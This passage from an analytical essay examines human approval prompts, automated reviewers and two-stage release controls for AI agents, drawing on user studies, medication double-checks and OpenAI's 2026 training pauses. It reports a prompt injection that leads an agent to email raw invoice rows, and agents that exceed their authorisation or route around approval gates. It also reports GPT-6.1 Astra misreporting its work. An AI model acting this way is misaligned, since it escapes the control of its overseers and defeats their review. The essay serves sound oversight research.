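If an objection from either the person or the automated reviewer had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer would have caught alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The early and late rates also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, and may have been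 less careful from the start.

The experiment recorded approvals, so its results don't show which testers missed the danger and which saw it but didn't care. They had little reason to care, because the workspace was artificial and none of their own files were at risk. A programmer about to delete a real project would probably check more carefully. But people may also take more care than usual when they know they're being evaluated.

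Anthropic was also testing its own product before making it the default, and its reviewer is likely to handle commands that the company considers clearly dangerous well. Its post does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in these sessions, and an approver who refused everything would score 100%. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But with real stakes, their detection rate would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode's.

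### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

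These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions and six serious cases. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic's post does not give the number of sessions in either group. Users could also choose their mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

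The grading is another weakness. If the grading model shared the reviewer's tendency to assume that the user had agreed, it would undercount the harm that auto mode let through, making auto mode look safer than it was. The post mentions no human check of the grades.

### A permitted step in a forbidden sequence

The testers could have recognised the danger from the command alone, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes cases where this is impossible. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to put the rows for individual invoices in a file called `report.csv`, which it then requests permission to email to the auditor.

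The user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The request breaks the user's instruction only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier, and a conventional approval screen doesn't show that.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

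| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

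The last screen quotes the user's original instruction and states the combined effect of the agent's steps in plain words: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It links this statement to the supporting steps in the log. The person still has to decide whether sending the attachment would break the instruction.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the full log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the consequence statement may have made no difference. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain those steps.

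The extra information on the consequence screen made decisions take about twice as long as with the short description, and participants rated the work as more demanding. At these speeds, reviewing a hundred requests would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Few people would accept the extra time for routine commands, but it would be reasonable for a handful of important ones.

Even the 24.2% may be optimistic, because every second request was unsafe, which gave participants good reason to keep looking. Unsafe requests were also common in Yan's experiment, where people who had to approve every action allowed about 40% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command and approved it 86% of the time. The tasks differed too much to attribute the gap to rarity alone, but a manager who sees one fraudulent invoice a year is more like Anthropic's testers.

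### Tracing where the data came from

The consequence statement is useful only if the software can work out what the agent has done. The researchers built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's account. When the agent writes a file, the monitor assumes the file may contain data from every source that went into it. It therefore treats `report.csv` as containing raw invoice rows, and would do so even if the agent had copied only the totals.

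Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the monitor's record is incomplete, "unknown".

In a test without human participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. The researchers then used the monitor to block any action it judged a violation or "unknown", with two small language models as the agents. Unsafe effects fell from 52 to six in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to seven in 120 on the other. Each agent completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks.

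Much of this success came from the monitor's running record of earlier steps. The full monitor detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed the record. With some of the data missing, it detected 51, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. A company whose agent uses tools from several suppliers could easily have gaps in its record.

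False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. If one action in 1,000 were a violation and the monitor kept the same error rates, only about one alert in 48 would be genuine. The researchers matched the legitimate actions in the test to the attacks, so ordinary work should cause fewer false alarms. Still, sending every alert to a person could bring back the fatigue the monitor was meant to relieve.

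### Why people say yes

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Most of these users had therefore turned the requests off rather than overlooked a warning. They accepted the risk because a single session could otherwise involve hundreds of requests.

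People who did get a request often couldn't tell what the action would do. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The approval request showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One option also allowed similar editing commands in future. A short command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as obscure because, like `make`, it runs instructions stored in a separate file.

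*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line. Products give clearer previews for file edits, showing the file before and after the change, but these edits are often easy to undo. Users get no such preview for commands that could do more damage.

The collection consists of public reports of things going wrong, so it can't show how many harmful commands people refused. It does show that mistakes can cause permanent loss, which happened in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was recoverable.

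Interviews give a better idea of how people come to approve requests without reading them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "I stopped caring" after many similar requests.

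Time pressure had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read nothing and tested the result afterwards. Others said that constant clicking defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

In the survey, 57% of respondents also said they were more likely to grant permission if experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its maker. This is sensible up to a point, because a reliable agent needs less checking. But even a hundred good commands are little evidence of whether a hostile web page has just misled the agent.

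About three-quarters of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two-thirds said the same of unexpected requests. These are self-reports, and may overstate how carefully the practitioners check requests when they are busy.

Salerno and colleagues warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. This complicates Yan's suggestion to turn repeated decisions into narrow standing rules. If a manager has approved ten payments without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would keep approving similar payments unread.

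### Are experts more careful?

Anthropic's participants were professional testers, but they weren't responsible for the software they were working on. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands. They found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one kind without close review.

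Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap that could be due to chance. Reading the finished code can't replace checking the commands an agent runs, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

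The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than the other developers. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve some actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who didn't). Learning about the risks may not be the cause, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and answer more requests. However, the association remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

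An expert may also recognise a harmless command at a glance, so approving without close review isn't necessarily a mistake. The survey did not measure how many dangerous commands these developers would miss. To find out, researchers would have to insert harmless imitations of dangerous commands into experts' ordinary work.

A hospital simulation comes closer to measuring how often trained staff notice problems. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors faced eight planted errors and hazards involving opioid drugs. They correctly identified or avoided a median of six. But only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the electronic record. Noticing either error requires comparing two pieces of information, as a manager must do to notice that 9032 is not the supplier's usual account.

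### Adding a second approver

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers have studied this practice for decades, and it resembles a rule that two managers must approve a large payment.

The evidence that double-checking reduces medication administration errors is weak. PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) summarises a review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues that found 13 studies, only three of high quality. One of the three showed fewer errors with double-checking. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another showed no association between double-checking and errors, and that the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

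In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses usually did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Checks were often "primed": the second nurse already knew the answer the first expected. Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that primed checks made little difference to the number or severity of errors compared with a single check.

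The same study found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked without being required to. Perhaps nurses who choose to ask for a check have a specific doubt, which their colleague takes seriously. But the nurses who asked may have been more careful in other ways.

Zhao and colleagues list reasons checks fail or don't happen, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Two people can each rely on the other to find the mistake, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. A junior accountant may hesitate in much the same way after seeing that the finance director has already approved a payment.

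Other studies are more favourable to double-checking. An older comparison cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, or one fewer error per about 1,160 medicines. The researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, a retrospective audit, links double-checking to lower odds that an error caused harm, though an audit cannot show that the checking was the cause.

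The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that a shortage of good studies is no reason to abandon independent double checks, provided hospitals use them judiciously. This seems right for the few medicines where a mistake could be fatal, but it doesn't support requiring a second signature on everything.

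For agents, even an independent second approver would not help much if both people missed most dangerous commands. With Anthropic's average detection rate of 13.6%, the chance that at least one of two independent testers catches a dangerous command is 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Matching auto mode's 89% would take about 15 independent testers. If the second person follows the first, the rate stays at 13.6%. A company that wants a second approver should hide the first person's answer and have the second look up the account number separately.

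### Better requests or automated decisions

Zhong and colleagues prefer reducing the number of approval requests to adding approvers. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent change files freely but holds the changes until the user reviews them together at the end. It requests approval in advance only for access that nobody can undo, such as reading a password. In their tests, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks, and the remaining changes stayed on hold for the user. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

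In the independent test described earlier, however, there was slightly more harm with YoloFS than with no approval step. A review at the end also has the same weakness as Coupa's batches of payments.

The remaining requests could show what a command does, not just its text, as Caper's reports do. Wu, Chen and their co-authors found that predicting a command's effects without a trial run helped automated approvers prevent harm, but did not stop them from blocking harmless commands. These approvers were models, but the 80-person study suggests that people also decide better when they are shown more facts.

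Anthropic's experiment strongly supports replacing routine approval requests. If people approve nearly everything and catch little of what the reviewer misses, asking them about every command wastes time and may give a company false confidence that somebody is checking. A gate can also stop violations without human help, as the invoice monitor did.

But clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a reviewer to judge. When Ji and colleagues tested an earlier version of auto mode on vague requests, it missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. They did not test whether people would have done better, although the user at least knows what they meant. The invoice monitor paper suggests sending the cases its software cannot decide, which are marked "unknown", to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

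The payment to 9032 is such a case. An automated reviewer can detect that the account is new, but it can't tell from the company's records whether the supplier has changed banks. In the request, the company could ask the manager to make the phone call that Massachusetts recommends and enter the name of the person who confirmed the change. A busy manager could still make up a name, but would have to do so deliberately.

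## Do two-stage release controls suit autonomous AI agents?

Phoning the supplier is a practical check because few invoices need it, the payment can wait, and the supplier knows its own account number. Nuclear launch procedures also depend on favourable circumstances, such as how rarely anyone would use them. Much of an agent's work lacks these advantages, so whether a two-stage release control suits an agent depends on the action. Six conditions matter most:

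- Someone can list the actions in advance.
- The actions are rare enough for a person to review.
- Every route to the effect passes through the gate.
- The approval channel is independent of the agent.
- A delay is tolerable.
- The approver can judge the consequence.

### Weapons and payments

A nuclear launch meets most of these conditions. The strike options are on a prepared list, and no president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. A land-based missile needs codes and keys from outside, and it can't issue its own launch order or persuade an officer to approve one. Time is the weak point, because the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Launch crews also can't judge the consequences, since they check only whether the order is genuine.

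Two-stage release controls suit other weapons less well. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, too little time to wait for better information or to question the system's classification.

Supplier payments are far more common than missile launches, but they suit two-stage release in other ways. A bank transfer has only a few fields that matter, the money usually leaves through the bank, and most suppliers can wait a day to be paid. Standing rules and signed payment mandates can handle routine payments, so a person only needs to review the unusual ones.

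A missile without its codes stays in its silo, and an unreleased transfer stays in its queue, but an agent that is refused may try another method. This persistence is part of what makes agents useful. It also means that an agent's release controls have to cover methods that nobody expected it to use.

| Condition | Coding agent on a laptop | Supplier payment | Change to live infrastructure | Wider access or more training for a new model |
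|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions can be listed | Only a few | Yes | Partly | Yes, as stages |
| Rare enough to review | No | Yes, with good triggers | Planned changes only | Yes |
| Every route passes the gate | Only with a tight sandbox | If only the gate can instruct the bank | Seldom | Release does, but harm can come earlier |
| Independent approval channel | Weak on a shared computer | Yes, with a trusted display | Yes, if kept separate | People decide, partly on evidence from models |
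| Delay is tolerable | Not for routine commands | Usually | Not during an outage | Yes, at a commercial cost |
| Approver can judge the consequence | Often not | Yes, with a phone call | Partly | Partly |
| **Does two-stage release suit it?** | Only for a few actions | Yes | For planned changes | For each stage, but not for control within it |

### A coding agent on a laptop

Two-stage release controls suit coding agents least. Anthropic estimates that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Nobody can list the effects of every shell command in advance, and people catch few of the dangerous commands. If the agent can control the screen that shows the approval prompt, it might answer it in the user's place.

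Delay is also a problem, because companies increasingly run these agents when nobody is watching. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. A team at Adobe uses an agent to build and check pricing pages, and its engineers receive the finished changes. An approval request at 3 a.m. could delay either job for hours.

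Both companies still have a person review the result before it goes into use. There are far fewer finished changes than commands, and each gives the reviewer something complete to examine. But this review covers only the code, so it could miss a data leak that happened overnight.

Two-stage release makes sense for a short list of actions that take effect outside the agent's workspace, such as publishing code, sending data to a new destination or deleting shared files. For everything else, a sandbox and an automated reviewer are a better use of effort than more approval prompts.

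### A supplier payment

The supplier payment suits two-stage release well, though the company has to do some work first. Coupa's agent handled 2,395 payments in five weeks. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 400 hours, which is full-time work for two people. If the company checked only payments to new or changed accounts, and these made up 2% of the total, it would have about 48 to check, or roughly two each working day. That would take eight hours over the five weeks.

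The company also has to keep the bank credentials in the gate, so that the agent can't pay by another route, and require a separate release for each change to the supplier's record.

The other conditions are easier to meet. The manager can approve on a trusted display, and waiting risks at most a discount and some goodwill. The maximum loss is also clearer than in most decisions about software, since a wrong payment of 940 dollars can lose only that amount.

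### A change to live infrastructure

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* describes two agents that repair live infrastructure, meaning the servers, networks and databases that customers are using. The first finds a network fault at 2 a.m., checks that its proposed repair is within set limits, and makes the repair. A person reads the records in the morning. The second, at another organisation, also repairs a fault overnight, but makes three other changes that are broader than anyone intended. Nothing required the agent to flag those changes, so the reviewer assumes that all is well.

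Whether to wake an engineer to approve a repair depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose an outage costs 1,000 dollars a minute, an engineer takes 20 minutes to answer, and a bad repair would cost another 500,000 dollars. If the engineer would catch 80% of bad repairs, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad repair is above 5%. For a planned change with the same possible loss and catch rate, asking might take only ten minutes of the engineer's time, worth 10 dollars. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad change is above one in 40,000.

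These figures are invented, but the gap between them is large enough to justify different rules. Planned changes should wait for a person's approval. For emergencies, the company can decide in advance which repairs an agent may make alone, preferably small ones that it can reverse.

An approver's ability to judge an action's consequences depends on what the request contains. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. A person who saw the task and the chosen role side by side could spot the mismatch. In another incident, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on a cluster, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The command alone might not show how many systems it would affect, so the approval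 screen should include that number.

For infrastructure changes, the weakest point of two-stage release is that an agent may be able to bypass the approval gate. Administrators typically have several ways to change the same server, and an agent with an administrator's credentials has them too. Approval is therefore largely voluntary unless the company gives the agent a narrower account that can only propose changes, and lets the gate apply them.

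### Wider access for a new model

When a developer gives a new model wider access, it releases a system that will take many actions of its own. OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026. Most of the evidence about them comes from OpenAI, which has an interest both in appearing careful and in getting its models to customers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it before the model continues.

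Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no counts. This is fairly weak evidence, since the test covered known failures and the model did not necessarily repeat them in the replay. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and it restored only limited access, with monitoring. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

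Limited access is reasonable when nobody can predict the consequences of a full release. The developer approves a small step, watches the results and then decides on the next one. This works only if the early failures are small and somebody notices them.

### Decisions to resume training

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it to anyone. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Whoever decides to start or resume this training is therefore also permitting the model to act.

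In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

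OpenAI was able to pause a major training run, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Stopping a run has to be much faster than approving one. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the default is to stop. In a training run on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That appears to be far longer than the rule allowed.

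OpenAI has since described a faster switch. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a "control room" that can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the new switch would save little time if most of the delay in September came from deciding what to do.

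After the September run, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of agents attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI therefore had some new evidence when it decided to resume, but it produced that evidence itself and judged whether it was sufficient.

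On 22 October two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

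### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

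If a model acts without asking, an instruction such as "confirm before acting" is even less reliable, so the runtime has to hold the action. Misreporting also undermines any later review that relies on the model's own summary of its work.

According to Mint, OpenAI faced a trade-off between making GPT-6.1 Astra more persistent and making sure it did nothing unauthorised. The model was better than its predecessor at sticking with difficult tasks, so a company that measured only completed tasks might have counted it as an improvement.

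A good test result for one model is a poor reason to loosen release controls for the next. On 1 September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date. In one of the company's tests, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal of an action. Less than a month later, the planned successor was worse than Astra at staying within its authorisation.

The evidence about GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI found it far more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to respect explicit restrictions. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The tests measured different things, so both results could be right, but anyone deciding on a release would face a difficult judgment.

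It is hard to know how much OpenAI lost by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal business one, since the model would not have been good for users. Thezvi also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. The case shows that OpenAI will withhold a model that customers might dislike, but it is weaker evidence of whether the company would withhold one that was dangerous but very profitable.

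### Who releases a model

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The model has no vote, so the decisions are independent of the agent, as a release control requires. But the people who decide are also responsible for a business that loses money when a release is late.

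The reviewers also rely partly on other models. OpenAI's monitoring sends possible problems to automated investigators. If those investigators share a weakness with the model under review, it could affect the evidence, and a human signature at the end would not correct that.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-like access Altman pledged in September. OpenAI still makes the decision, though the assessors can improve the evidence and make a bad decision more embarrassing.

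OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The new process includes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases covered only reinforcement learning, and the company called them an "aspirational north star", as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

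Two-stage release suits decisions such as whether to train or sell a model well, because they are few and important and most can wait. OpenAI also treats these decisions as separate, so permission to train a model does not include permission to sell it. Within each stage, however, the model may take thousands of actions that no safety review has covered. Sandboxes, limits and monitoring have to control those actions.

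### Routes without a gate

An approval step protects only the routes it covers. In 2026, agents reached systems outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times.

The effect on a company's protection is easy to calculate:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach the gate × share caught there

If half of the harmful actions reach the gate and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the gate stops 40% of the total. Raising the reviewer's catch rate to 90% increases this to only 45%. If the company instead closes routes that bypass the gate, so that 90% of harmful actions reach it, the original reviewer stops 72%.

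These numbers are hypothetical, and a company can't count the routes it doesn't know about. Still, the calculation suggests that a company should start with the agent's credentials and network access, then improve the approval screen. OpenAI's decision to train its frontier models without live internet access follows this logic, because it removes a whole class of routes regardless of how a reviewer might judge each action.

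Closing routes also adds a barrier that can fail independently of the reviewer, much as the two strong links in a nuclear weapon respond to different signals. For example, a network block works just as well when the reviewing manager is tired. The block and the review are less independent if the same administrator account controls both.

### Where human release belongs

IBM argues that a company should identify the categories of high-stakes actions that a person must release and enforce that requirement with cryptography, because a log only records a mistake after it has happened. This is sensible for actions that are costly, rare and hard to reverse. IBM, Auth0 and Yubico each sell part of the system they recommend, so they benefit if companies put more actions in those categories.

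The categories are also harder to draw than IBM's example of a 500,000-dollar transfer suggests, as the 940-dollar payment to 9032 shows.

Anthropic argues for automated review of routine actions, and human reviewers' low catch rates support this. Some of its other evidence is less convincing. It reports that team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, but these users may already have been more active. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the automated reviewer refuses an action in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic treats as a sign that the reviewer is useful. False alarms alone could explain that figure. At Anthropic's own false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

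Anthropic sells the agent, which is more valuable if it can run longer without interruption. But Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, so its disagreement with IBM is mostly about actions whose stakes are unclear.

The TechRadar article, written by an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, goes further and argues that people should supervise outcomes instead of individual actions. It says that approval can become a formality and that reviewing every action prevents organisations from getting the full benefit of autonomy. It recommends limiting agents to suggestions at first and widening their permissions as they prove reliable. It also cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to remove people from the approval loop within a year, but this expectation is not evidence that doing so will be safe.

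Supervising outcomes works when people can still correct the result. An engineer can reverse many network changes afterwards, but a finance manager can't count on recovering a transfer that has already settled. Reviewers also need the runtime's records, since an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra might leave something out of its summary.

OpenAI's argument for supervising long-running agents is stronger, because its monitor can act before the work is finished. The monitor can also look for a forbidden result across many permitted steps. For GPT-6 Astra, it can pause a task for a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action. If software connects to the model directly, the task stops instead.

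Human release therefore has a smaller but still important role. It should be used where an effect becomes hard to reverse and a person has, or can find, information that the software lacks. The changed bank account meets both conditions, while most shell commands meet neither. Some catastrophic actions should have no approval route.

### Human oversight under EU law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has a general rule on human oversight, Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The systems that the Act classes as high-risk include certain ones used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting of use.

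Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Among other things, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

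A company could satisfy much of this by supervising outcomes, as long as its staff could still step in. The Act mentions automation bias, but a warning in the training material is unlikely to prevent approval fatigue.

The requirement is much stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras matched a visitor with someone on a list of banned fans, two qualified members of staff would have to confirm the match before the stadium could turn the visitor away because of it.

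The law creates a two-stage release control here, since the system's identification alone does not permit the action. But the two people verify only the identification, not whether the resulting action is wise.

The Act's introductory text suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. But a log of two answers doesn't necessarily show that the second person reached theirs independently, a weakness also found in many hospital double-checks. Mistaken identifications could do some of the most harm in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, yet EU or national lawmakers can exempt systems used there if they consider the two-person rule disproportionate.

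The rule does not cover biometric systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the manager's fingerprint on a passkey does not need two people to verify it. Most of the other examples here also fall outside Article 14. An ordinary coding agent or invoice agent is not on the Act's high-risk list. An infrastructure agent could be, if it serves as a safety component in running services such as an electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. A developer's decision to release a general-purpose model comes under a different part of the Act.

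Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027, Article 14 does not require the stadium to ask even one person before it acts on a match, although other laws, including data protection law, may restrict what it does.
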